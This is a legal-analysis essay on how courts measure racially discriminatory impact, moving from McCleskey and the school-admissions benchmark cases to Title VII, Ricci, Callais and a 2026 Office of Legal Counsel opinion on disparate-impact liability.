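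Powell's second reason is convincing for juries but much weaker for a prosecutor's office. A district attorney is responsible for the office's decisions much as a jury commission is responsible for its list. If those decisions are hard to explain years later, that is partly because the office kept no record of its reasons. The weakness in Blackmun's argument is the small number of comparable cases. One death sentence among 17 defendants is not a pattern. The figures for all murder cases in the county pointed the same way, but Powell gave such a small sample limited weight.

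Brennan's dissent relied on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. He argued that it requires a defendant to show only a serious risk of an arbitrary sentence, not a discriminatory purpose. In the middle range of cases, 34 of every 100 defendants with white victims received a death sentence. If their victims had been black, only 14 would have. Brennan concluded that race had more likely than not decided McCleskey's sentence, because it accounted for 20 of those 34 death sentences. He sometimes applied this proportion to everyone convicted, but it holds only for those sentenced to death.

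The calculation also assumes that Baldus controlled for every important difference between the two groups of cases. If he did, the result seems to be at least some evidence about McCleskey. Courts use similar statistical analysis in employment cases under Title VII. Powell's better argument was that defendants facing a death sentence, unlike employees in the same job, do not share a common standard.

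Brennan described the majority's worry about further claims as "a fear of too much justice". He also argued that race differs from a defendant's looks because the Constitution specifically forbids its use. Justice Stevens suggested that Georgia could keep the death penalty for the most serious murders, where the study found no effect of race. Powell replied that this would only move the borderline and that cases near the new one would be just as hard to explain.

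Scott Phillips and Justin Marceau later followed the cases in the Baldus study to the end of the legal process. They found that defendants convicted of killing white people were 17 times more likely to be executed, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*. The disparity now looks worse than it did in 1987, but the new finding would probably not have changed the outcome. The majority had already assumed that the original figures were sound, and it objected to using figures from many cases to prove what had happened in one.

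## Choosing the benchmark for measuring impact

Warren McCleskey had strong statistics but could not prove that anyone in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Some parents who challenge school admissions rules, by contrast, have evidence that officials wanted to admit fewer children of one race, but children of that race still get in at a higher rate than others. On October 19, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* whether that higher rate defeats their claim.

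The Court will consider whether someone who challenges a facially neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool." "Aggregate" means across the group as a whole. If the Court requires this showing, no member of a group that makes up 40 percent of applicants and receives 45 percent of the places can win, whatever officials intended. A benchmark is the quantity against which a court compares a group's outcome to decide whether a rule has had an impact on it. The group's share of applicants is one benchmark, and others can give different answers.

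### Montgomery County's magnet programs

Montgomery County, a Maryland suburb of Washington, has four selective middle school programs, two in math and science and two in the humanities. Parents used to apply for their children, and the district chose students by grades, teacher recommendations and scores on the Cognitive Abilities Test, or CogAT. In 2013–14, Asian American students made up 14.8 percent of the district's enrollment but held nearly half of the magnet seats. Black and Hispanic students made up nearly half of enrollment but held less than 15 percent of the seats. The figures come from the trial judge's 2022 opinion, which the parents who sued included in the Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026).

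After a consultant recommended new criteria in 2016, the district introduced what it called a field test, in which it screened every fifth grader instead of waiting for parents to apply. It also made admission harder for students whose local middle school would have enough strong classmates to fill an advanced class. From 2019 it added local norming, ranking a student's test score only against those of students at schools with similar poverty levels. The same score earns a higher percentile at a school where scores are generally lower.

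The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the parents' request for Supreme Court review, reports that Asian American students' share of invitations to Takoma Park Middle School's science program fell from 45.6 percent in the three years before the field test to 31.5 percent in the three years under it. The parents also told the Court that the share "dropped by half" at both programs in the northern part of the county. Their complaint supports this only for the humanities program, where the share fell from 58.2 to 30.3 percent. At the northern science program, it fell from 66.0 to 50.6 percent.

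The choice of baseline years also affects the measured impact. According to the complaint, the Asian American share at Takoma Park fell from 52.3 percent in 2016 to 39.3 percent in 2017, the last year before the field test of the new criteria. A comparison with 2017 alone would therefore make the field test look much less harmful than a comparison with the three-year average does.

The parents sued in September 2020. Judge Paula Xinis let the case proceed in 2021, reasoning that the drop in admissions was enough to show an impact. She also found it plausible that the county had set out to increase the share of some racial groups and, necessarily, decrease that of others. One school board member had warned that if the district expanded access "blindly", it would be in the same position years later.

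By then the district had replaced the field test because it did not want to gather children indoors for the CogAT during the pandemic. Under the new plan, a student needs an A in the relevant subjects, an above-grade reading level and a locally normed score at the 85th percentile or higher on another standardized test. A lottery then chooses among the students who qualify. Those not chosen get advanced classes at their local school.

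The parents changed their lawsuit to challenge the lottery. They argued that local norming makes it harder for Asian American students to qualify, because many of them attend low-poverty schools with high scores. According to the Association for Education Fairness, students at the lowest-poverty schools had to reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district in math, while students at the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. The parents obtained these figures after Xinis dismissed their case in 2022, so she did not consider them in that ruling.

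The Montgomery County Board of Education, in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), answered that nobody can steer a random draw toward a racial result. It stressed that different officials had adopted the lottery, for reasons connected with the pandemic, and that the parents had quoted no racial remark by any of them. It also said that the Asian American share had fallen at only two of the four programs and had risen at the other two. The table in Xinis's opinion shows a rise at only one:

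| Program | Asian American share of admitted students, last field test year | First lottery year | Share of the pool, first lottery year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takoma Park (science) | 35.4% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Clemente (science) | 44.4% | 29.3% | 16.5% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 23.9% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| King (humanities) | 24.3% | 32.0% | 16.5% |

Xinis dismissed the case partly because the Asian American share of admitted students at every program was well above the group's share of the pool (last column). She had earlier used the drop from previous years as her benchmark, which she now thought was a mistake. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and Virginia, upheld the dismissal in February 2026. The parents conceded that they could not meet the standard the court had set in 2023 in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*.

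### Why the Fourth Circuit compares admissions with applications

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, or TJ, is a highly selective public school in Virginia. In late 2020, the Fairfax County school board dropped standardized tests from TJ's admissions process. It gave each public middle school a number of places equal to 1.5 percent of its eighth graders and left about 100 places open to everyone else. Asian American students had received between 65 and 75 percent of offers in each of the previous five years. In 2021 their share fell to 54.4 percent, which was still higher than their 48.6 percent share of applicants.

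A trial judge ruled for the parents who sued, relying largely on the drop. A divided Fourth Circuit reversed, holding that the parents had to show that Asian American students faced "proportionally more difficulty" than others in getting in. The parents could not meet that standard because Asian American applicants had the highest success rate of any racial group. Justia's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023), which quotes the majority's passage critically, says Asian Americans were the only group whose share of offers exceeded its share of applications. That is slightly wrong, since Hispanic students received 11.3 percent of offers and submitted 11.0 percent of applications.

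Judge Toby Heytens gave the best argument for this benchmark at an earlier stage of the case. A comparison with the past, he wrote, turns the old policy into a floor for judging every later one. Governments would then find it very hard to replace a policy that had an unintentional disparate impact. If Washington had replaced Test 21 with a fairer test, for example, the white share of successful police applicants would probably have fallen, but few people would call that a harm to white applicants.

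Heytens was right that the past is not a neutral baseline. But he overstated the danger, because impact alone does not establish a constitutional violation. A white applicant in Washington would still have had to prove that the city changed its test for a discriminatory purpose.

A group's total can also hide large changes within it. The number of low-income Asian American students admitted to TJ rose from 1 to 51 in the first year of the new policy. Some Asian American applicants had a much better chance than before, and others had a worse one.

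### One set of results, four benchmarks

Suppose a district has 100 places at a magnet school and 1,000 applicants. It takes the top fifth of applicants from low-poverty schools and the top fifth from high-poverty schools, then holds a lottery in which everyone who qualifies has a 1 in 2 chance. On average, the results are:

| | Group A | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from low-poverty schools | 300 | 300 |
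| Applicants from high-poverty schools | 100 | 300 |
| Qualifiers from low-poverty schools | 70 | 50 |
| Qualifiers from high-poverty schools | 20 | 60 |
| Places | 45 | 55 |

Suppose also that Group A makes up 20 percent of the district's school-age children and won 60 of the 100 places under the old policy. The lowest qualifying score is 90 at low-poverty schools and 70 at high-poverty ones.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Does the policy harm Group A? |
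|---|---|---|
| Previous share | 60% of places before, 45% now | Yes |
| Applicant share | 40% of applicants, 45% of places | No |
| School-age population | 20% of children, 45% of places | No |
| Individual applicant's chance | With a score of 85: none from a low-poverty school, 1 in 2 from a high-poverty school | Yes, for some members |

If Group A won 35 places instead of 45, the applicant benchmark would show harm, but the population benchmark still would not. In March 2026, a trial judge in Boston adopted the population benchmark, holding that challengers must show that a group's share of places fell below its share of the school-age population, not just below its share of applicants. An appeal is pending.

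The individual benchmark is the hardest to interpret. The two cutoffs differ by school, so a child outside Group A who scores 85 at a low-poverty school has no chance either. The gap between the cutoffs affects Group A more because three-quarters of its applicants attend low-poverty schools, compared with half of the other applicants. None of the four benchmarks can show whether the district chose those cutoffs because of Group A, which is a question of purpose.

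A district can also change the applicant benchmark by changing who counts as an applicant. In 2017, when parents still had to apply, Asian American students made up 31.7 percent of Takoma Park's applicants and received 39.3 percent of invitations, about 1.2 times their share of the pool. By 2019 the district was screening every fifth grader, and Asian American students made up 19.2 percent of the pool. In the first lottery year they made up 13.2 percent of the pool and 20.8 percent of those admitted, about 1.6 times their share of the pool. Relative to their share of the pool, they did better under the lottery than in 2017, although their share of the places fell by almost half.

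Screening everyone has good reasons behind it, including that it finds able children whose parents would never have applied. But when a district screens all its fifth graders, they all become the applicant pool, so the applicant and population benchmarks are practically the same. A group with many strong students can also exceed its share more easily.

The parents' complaint suggests using top scorers as the benchmark. It estimates that Asian American students made up about 35 percent of the fifth graders who reached the top level on Maryland's 2019 math test. They won 24 percent of the places in the two science programs in 2021, so by this benchmark the lottery did harm them. But this comparison assumes that top scorers have the best claim to a place, and the district had decided that every student above its cutoffs could benefit from the program. A court has to resolve this disagreement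 about which children are similarly situated before it can choose the right percentage.

### Where the appeals courts disagree

The First Circuit followed the Fourth in *Boston Parent Coalition* (2023), in which parents challenged new admissions rules at Boston's three exam schools. According to the Association for Education Fairness, the trial judge had found that three of the seven members of the city's School Committee "harbored some form of racial animus". The judge had also found that the committee chose the rules because of their effect on racial demographics. The parents still lost because they could not show an impact on the group as a whole.

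The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. Justice Samuel Alito (2024), dissenting in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, called the Fourth Circuit's decision "patently incorrect and dangerous". He argued that the decision lets officials discriminate against any racial group that continues to do better than others. In his Boston dissent, he objected that the lower court had made direct evidence of hostility legally irrelevant. Justice Clarence Thomas joined both dissents. Justice Neil Gorsuch shared Alito's concerns about the Boston ruling and urged lower courts to consider them in future cases.

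Two other appeals courts have since taken a different approach. In *Chinese American Citizens Alliance v. Adams* (2024), the Second Circuit considered a program that helps low-income students enter New York City's selective high schools. The city had changed who was eligible, so some Asian American students could not compete for about a fifth of the places. The total number of Asian American students admitted still rose in some years. The court held that a racially motivated policy that excludes individuals because of race "is not immunized from strict scrutiny because it underperforms" against the group.

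The Third Circuit agreed in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia* (2026). The shares of white and Asian American students at Philadelphia's selective schools had dropped substantially under new admissions criteria. The court held that showing a group-wide impact is one way to prove discriminatory impact, but not the only way.

The Montgomery County Board of Education denied that the courts are divided. It pointed out that all four require both a discriminatory purpose and some discriminatory impact. It also read *Coalition for TJ* as holding only that a one-year drop is not enough by itself. On that reading, falling below the applicant share would be stronger evidence, but a challenger could use other evidence instead.

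The board is right about the common ground, but its reading of *Coalition for TJ* is hard to accept. The majority wrote that the parents were "obliged" to show proportionally more difficulty. In the Montgomery County case, the Fourth Circuit said that without an impact under the *Coalition for TJ* standard, the claim lacked an "essential element". The New York challengers apparently could not have met that standard in the years when Asian American admissions rose.

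### Harm to one child or to a group

The parents argue that equal protection belongs to individuals, so a child should not have to show that officials also harmed enough other children of the same race. Their lawyer, Chris Kieser, made this point to Reuters (Chung, 2026, *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*). Justice White reasoned in *Davis* that a black applicant's claim was no stronger because many other black applicants had also failed, and the parents in effect argue that the success of other Asian American applicants, even many of them, should not weaken an Asian American child's claim.

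The parents also argue that a district could use the applicant benchmark to justify the conduct that the benchmark should help expose. The district could decide what share of places each race should have, choose neutral criteria that produce those shares, and then cite the shares as its defense. The Court has long condemned such racial balancing, most recently in its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard.

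The same objection applies whichever group officials target. Suppose a fire department's managers change its entrance exam because they want fewer black recruits, and say so in their emails. Black applicants had been passing at twice the rate of others, and after the change they pass at a rate only slightly higher than others. The managers have discriminated and partly succeeded, but under the Fourth Circuit's rule no black applicant could win a lawsuit over the change.

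The school board's best reply comes from *Arlington Heights*, in which the Court told judges to ask whether an action "bears more heavily on one race than another". Answering that question requires a comparison between races, which one child's experience cannot provide. If a single lost place were enough to show impact, nearly any new admissions rule would have an impact on every racial group, because some child in each group would have done better under the old rule. The impact requirement would then screen out very few cases, and their outcomes would depend almost entirely on purpose.

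That result seems acceptable, because the Court has treated discriminatory purpose as the constitutional wrong since *Davis*. The applicant share is useful evidence, and a group that does well by that measure will often have trouble proving that officials meant to keep it out. But it is a poor requirement, because a group with unusually strong applicants can exceed its share even under rules designed to hold it back, and the district can change the share by widening the pool.

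### What a ruling would settle

The parents had asked the Court whether they must show an impact before a judge may consider evidence of intent. The board answered that the case did not raise this issue, because Xinis had considered the evidence of intent and found it insufficient. The Court rewrote the question to cover only the benchmark. If the Court rejects the Fourth Circuit's benchmark, it can still leave open what kind of impact is enough.

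The parents could therefore win in the Supreme Court and lose their case afterward. The Fourth Circuit has not ruled on intent, and the evidence about the lottery is much weaker than the evidence in Boston. The parents rely on what officials said about the field test and on the district's decision to keep local norming. Xinis thought the pandemic and the change of leadership had broken the link between the two policies. The board also cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), which concerned the government's decision to end Haitians' temporary protection from deportation. Officials had made hostile remarks about Haitians, but the Court found that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation.

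The Court has not agreed to decide whether wanting more black and Hispanic students is itself a discriminatory purpose. When the number of places is fixed, more places for some groups mean fewer for others. Under *Feeney*, that loss counts as discriminatory only if officials acted at least partly because of it. A board may intend the loss as much as the gain if it wants a program to match the district's racial makeup, but may merely accept the loss if it wants to find talented children in poor neighborhoods.

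On November 6, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the deadlines for written arguments. The parents' brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the school board's on January 19, 2027. Chung reports that the Court should rule by the end of June.

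## Applying disparate-impact statutes within constitutional limits

The parents in the Montgomery County case must prove a discriminatory purpose, however the Supreme Court decides to measure impact. A job applicant who fails an employer's test often does not have to, because Title VII makes employers liable for an unjustified disparate impact regardless of their purpose. In *Davis*, Justice White left it to legislatures to extend liability this far. But an employer worried about unequal results may start making decisions by race, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether the Constitution allows a statute to push employers to do so.

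### Griggs and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Duke Power, an electric company, required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. These requirements excluded black workers far more often than white ones. The lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment, and that good intentions do not excuse them.

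The finding about Duke Power's intentions was doubtful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounted in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. Lawyers still disagree about whether *Griggs* is about useless barriers or intentional discrimination that was hard to prove.

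The Court made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other employees were white. The Court held that this contrast proved little, because the employer might not have caused it, and that workers must identify the particular practice responsible. It also required the workers to persuade the judge that the practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that last burden to the employer but kept the requirement of a particular practice. A Title VII case now has three steps:

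1. The plaintiff proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

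### A worked example

At the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose an ambulance service gives applicants for dispatcher jobs a reading test:

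| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 240 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Black | 200 | 72 | 36% | 0.6 |

The ratio of 0.6 is well below the threshold. Black applicants would have needed a pass rate of 48 percent, or 96 passes, to reach it.

The rule is crude, especially when there are very few or very many applicants. If 6 of 10 white applicants and 2 of 5 black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more black applicant passing would raise it to 1. With 5,000 applicants in each group and pass rates of 60 and 51 percent, the ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the rule. Yet if the groups were equally likely to pass, a gap that large would be about nine standard deviations from the expected gap of zero. Under the Guidelines, agencies should therefore also consider statistical significance and sample size.

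At the second step, the service might show that dispatchers with higher scores send fewer ambulances to the wrong address. Employers call this validation. Without such evidence, the service will probably lose.

If the test does predict performance, the applicants might propose an exercise in which they handle recorded emergency calls. If the exercise predicted mistakes equally well, cost no more, and gave pass rates of 60 and 51 percent, the service would be liable for refusing to switch. But if the exercise needed three examiners for every applicant, the service could probably keep its test.

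Unequal results alone are therefore not enough for liability under Title VII, but the employer must justify them with a considerably better reason than the one Justice White accepted in *Davis*.

### Discarding a test after seeing the results

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from promotion exams that New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The black pass rate was 54 percent of the white rate, and the Hispanic rate was 34 percent. The city feared that black and Hispanic firefighters would sue under Title VII if it used the results, so it discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

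The firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* won 5 to 4. Justice Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the exam results because the successful candidates were mostly white, which is disparate treatment. The city could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The failure rates satisfied the first step of a Title VII case, but the city lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative. Kennedy added that, before giving a test, employers may still consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

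The Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII and left open whether the Constitution would have permitted New Haven's action even if the city had shown a strong basis in evidence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing only for himself, thought the Court had postponed a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". He argued that Title VII places "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so.

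Scalia also considered whether disparate impact could be defended as an evidentiary tool for exposing intentional discrimination. But he doubted that Title VII fit this description, since an employer who acted in good faith, for nonracial reasons, could still be liable.

His objection is persuasive about New Haven, where particular people had earned promotions and lost them because of the racial makeup of the list. It is weaker for the ambulance service. If the service replaces its reading test with the call exercise before anyone applies, every applicant takes the same exercise and needs the same score. The service considered race when it looked for a better test, but it does not treat any applicant differently because of race.

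The Office of Legal Counsel would reject this distinction if the service made the change to alter the racial balance. In its view, even a neutral action taken for that purpose is intentional discrimination against the group that loses places. The Supreme Court has not settled the point.

### Limits on the remedy

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court faced the same concern under the Fair Housing Act. A Dallas nonprofit argued that Texas had given too many tax credits for low-income housing in black inner-city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court held, again 5 to 4, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. But Kennedy warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", because developers and agencies might adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits.

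He therefore described several safeguards. A plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, a requirement he called "robust causality". Courts should be wary of ordering racial targets as a remedy, and they must give defendants leeway to explain the valid interest a policy serves. A housing agency, for example, might fund apartments in the inner city to repair a declining neighborhood, or in the suburbs to give poor families access to better schools. Without that leeway, plaintiffs could challenge either choice.

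*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or *SFFA*, held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider race in admissions in the way they did. Although it was not a disparate-impact case, it limited race-based government action outside prisons almost entirely to remedying specific past instances of illegal discrimination. A city that promotes people by race to avoid a Title VII suit would have trouble showing that it was remedying such discrimination.

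The size of the constitutional problem depends on what counts as discrimination. The Court referred to past discrimination that violated "the Constitution or a statute", and an employer can violate Title VII through an unjustified disparate impact. When the Office of Legal Counsel quoted this passage, it inserted the bracketed word "intentional" before "discrimination". The Court may understand the phrase that way, but it did not say so.

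### Section 2 after Callais

The Supreme Court limited liability for unequal results the most in a case about voting. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbids racial discrimination in election rules, including how states draw districts. Black residents of Mobile, Alabama, made up 35 percent of the population but had never elected a candidate of their choice to the three-member city commission, because the whole city voted for every seat. They sued and lost in *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980) because the controlling opinion interpreted Section 2 to require proof of discriminatory purpose.

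In 1982, Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to cover any practice that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race. The amended section gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its population. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonable district, that its members voted together, and that the majority voted as a bloc that usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates. If they showed all three, the court considered all the circumstances.

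On April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Callais* that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act applies only when circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Justice Alito, writing for six justices, reasoned that Congress had passed the law to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only purposeful racial discrimination in voting. Congress may enforce a constitutional right but may not redefine it, so a ban on disparate impact alone would exceed its power.

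Alito said a court still does not have to find that the legislature intended to discriminate. In his example, a state's own districting criteria produce many possible maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects all of them and cannot give a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive without investigating what legislators were thinking.

Challengers must now produce an alternative map that they drew without using race as a criterion. The map must achieve all the state's lawful goals as well as the state's own map does, including any goal of helping one political party. Challengers must also show that party loyalty does not explain why black and white voters support different candidates.

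That last requirement can change the result. Suppose 85 percent of black voters and 30 percent of white voters in an area are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. A candidate wins 90 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans, regardless of race. About 77 percent of black voters and 31 percent of white voters will support the candidate. Challengers could have used that gap as evidence of racially polarized voting under *Gingles*, but they can't under *Callais*, because party affiliation accounts for all of it.

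Alito also changed the benchmark. The test under Section 2 is whether minority voters have "less opportunity" than others to elect their candidates. He measured opportunity by the chance that any voter would have under the state's permissible criteria. If a legislature draws a map to elect Republicans, black and white Democrats in the same district may both have little chance of electing their candidates.

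### Kagan's dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, argued that the majority had restored the rule Congress rejected in 1982. Civil rights lawyers had filed 60 suits over the dilution of minority votes in the year before *Bolden* and only 10 in the year after. A Senate report said that officials could nearly always offer a nonracial explanation and support it with a false trail of resolutions and speeches. The report also said that intent was the wrong question, since what mattered was whether minority voters had equal access to the process.

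Kagan used Louisiana's history to show that race-neutral rules can disenfranchise black voters. After Reconstruction, the state adopted voting rules that did not mention race, and the number of registered black voters fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. She argued that Congress may prohibit some rules with discriminatory results, even though the Fifteenth Amendment itself forbids only intentional discrimination, because much intentional discrimination would otherwise escape detection. The Court had accepted similar reasoning in 1980, when it upheld another part of the Act in *City of Rome v. United States*.

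The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) summarizes her practical objection that a state can now defend a map by saying it wanted to help a party. In states where most black voters are Democrats, a map that harms Democrats will usually harm black voters too.

Kagan has the better argument about the text, because Congress added "results in" specifically to reverse an intent requirement. Alito correctly replies that courts need not find intent, but that does not help challengers much. Under *Arlington Heights*, a challenger who proves that race was one motivating factor shifts the burden to the government, whereas under *Callais*, a challenger loses if either politics or race could explain the district. In this respect, the statute may now be harder to use than the ordinary constitutional test.

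Alito's concern about remedies is more convincing. The old interpretation of Section 2 led Louisiana to sort voters by race to create a majority-black district. Duke Power did not have to sort anyone by race to comply with *Griggs*, since it could drop requirements that did not help it choose good workers.

### "Our colorblind Constitution"

Five weeks later, the Court applied the new rules to Alabama. A trial court had held that the state's 2021 map, which had one majority-black district, probably violated Section 2, and the Supreme Court affirmed that ruling in 2023. Alabama then adopted another map with only one such district. After a trial, the trial court found that the legislature had intentionally discriminated, and it blocked the map. The Supreme Court set aside that order after *Callais*, but the trial court blocked the map again on largely the same grounds.

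On June 2, 2026, the Supreme Court let Alabama use the map while litigation continues in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026). The unsigned order begins by explaining that *Callais* had resolved a tension between Section 2 claims and "our colorblind Constitution". The Court faulted the trial court for treating Alabama's legal disagreement with an earlier ruling as proof of hostility to black voters. The challengers' alternative map had also failed to meet the state's goals of keeping the Gulf Coast together and avoiding placing incumbents in the same district.

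Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Jackson, pointed to the trial court's finding that Alabama had gone out of its way to make it "mathematically impossible" to have a second district where black voters could elect their candidate. She also objected that *Callais* had changed the test for discriminatory effects under Section 2 but not the test for intentional discrimination under the Fourteenth Amendment. Martin and Totenberg reported in *Supreme Court reinstates Republican-favored Alabama congressional districts* (2026) that the order meant the state would use six Republican-leaning districts and one Democratic-leaning district in its midterm elections.

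The order was preliminary, and the majority decided only that Alabama was likely to win. But the phrase "our colorblind Constitution" quickly became important outside voting law. It goes back to Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent from the Court's decision to uphold segregated railway cars in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896). The phrase naturally describes a rule against sorting people by race, but it does not settle whether Congress may require an employer to justify a neutral test that excludes many more black applicants than white ones.

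### The Justice Department's version of Title VII

The executive branch had begun retreating from disparate-impact liability before either decision. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 rejected such liability to the extent that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Title VI forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed parts of its Title VI regulations that had covered unintentional disparate impact.

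In February 2026, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the law's disparate-impact provisions, as the agency interpreted them, were constitutional. On June 9, a week after the Alabama order, the Office answered that they were not. It quoted the order's opening sentence but replaced the reference to vote-dilution claims under Section 2 with a bracketed reference to disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

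The Office did not conclude that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are invalid. It argued that they are constitutional only if they identify practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it proposed three corrections. They would affect the ambulance service as follows:

| Issue | The Office's reading | Effect on the ambulance service |
|---|---|---|
| Business necessity | Courts presume that a practice is job-related, and it need only be rational, convenient or helpful | It can probably keep the reading test without a validation study |
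| Causation | The plaintiff must show, from the first complaint onward, that the specific practice caused the impact | Little changes, because the pass rates are for one test |
| Alternatives | The plaintiff must prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost | It wins if the value of the call exercise is reasonably debatable |

The first correction makes by far the biggest difference. It comes close to rational-basis review, which White applied in *Davis* because he was interpreting the Constitution, not Title VII. It is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, in which Congress made the employer prove business necessity. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high school graduation, the kinds of requirements Duke Power could not justify in *Griggs*.

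The Office responded by pointing to Duke Power's history and timing as signs of a serious risk of intentional discrimination. On this view, *Griggs* could be decided the same way today, but for a different reason. But the Court in *Griggs* accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and said that Congress was concerned with consequences, not just motives.

The other two corrections have more support. The statute already requires a plaintiff to identify a particular practice, and the Court stressed causation in *Inclusive Communities*. The Office relied partly on *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must not cost more. But Congress tied the test for alternatives to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office may still be right about cost, because it could also cite a 1988 opinion by four justices with similar language.

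The Office also found the Uniform Guidelines' validation rules unlawful. It counted between 19 and 34 "essential" items that an employer must document, depending on the type of study, and considered this far more than the statute demands. It thought this burden encouraged employers to avoid it by hiring according to race. The Office still allowed statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. It did not address age discrimination.

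### Objections to the opinion

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, two law professors, replied in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribed how plaintiffs prove these claims, because Title VII does not require racial proportionality. They also say the Office offered no evidence that the law forces employers to discriminate. They argue that both the Commerce Clause and the Fourteenth Amendment gave Congress the power to pass these provisions.

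The Commerce Clause weakens the comparison with *Callais*. Alito limited Section 2 because Congress had passed it to enforce an amendment that forbids only intentional discrimination. Congress's power to regulate commerce has no such limit, so it can ban a useless hiring test much as it can set a minimum wage. The comparison may work better for state employers, since suits against them can depend on the Fourteenth Amendment.

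This reply does not defeat the Office's main argument that Congress may not use any of its powers to pressure employers into discriminating by race. Whether Title VII does so is partly a factual question. *Ricci* shows that it happened at least once, but the decision also gave employers a strong reason not to repeat New Haven's mistake. The claim that the statute "structurally compels" discrimination is much too strong without evidence about how often employers respond by using quotas, dropping poor tests or validating good ones.

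Former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang joined other former agency officials in another reply on July 1. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports their argument that Title VII has since 1964 prohibited both intentional discrimination and practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. The former officials criticized the Office for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and considered *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing districts.

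The former officials also worried about automated hiring. In September, Burrows (2026) argued in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the statute, a résumé-scoring system is judged as an older test is, by whether it measures what the job requires. A presumption of job-relatedness would let many employers avoid having to show this. That is a serious problem if an employer buys a system whose rejections it can't explain, because there may be no discriminatory intent to uncover.

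### Who can still sue

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides the executive branch, including the EEOC, but it does not bind courts or amend a statute. The EEOC has acted on the Office's opinion in stages, voting on June 30 to withdraw two documents on voluntary affirmative action, including a 1979 rule. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Background checks were among the practices the Office had presumed to be job-related.

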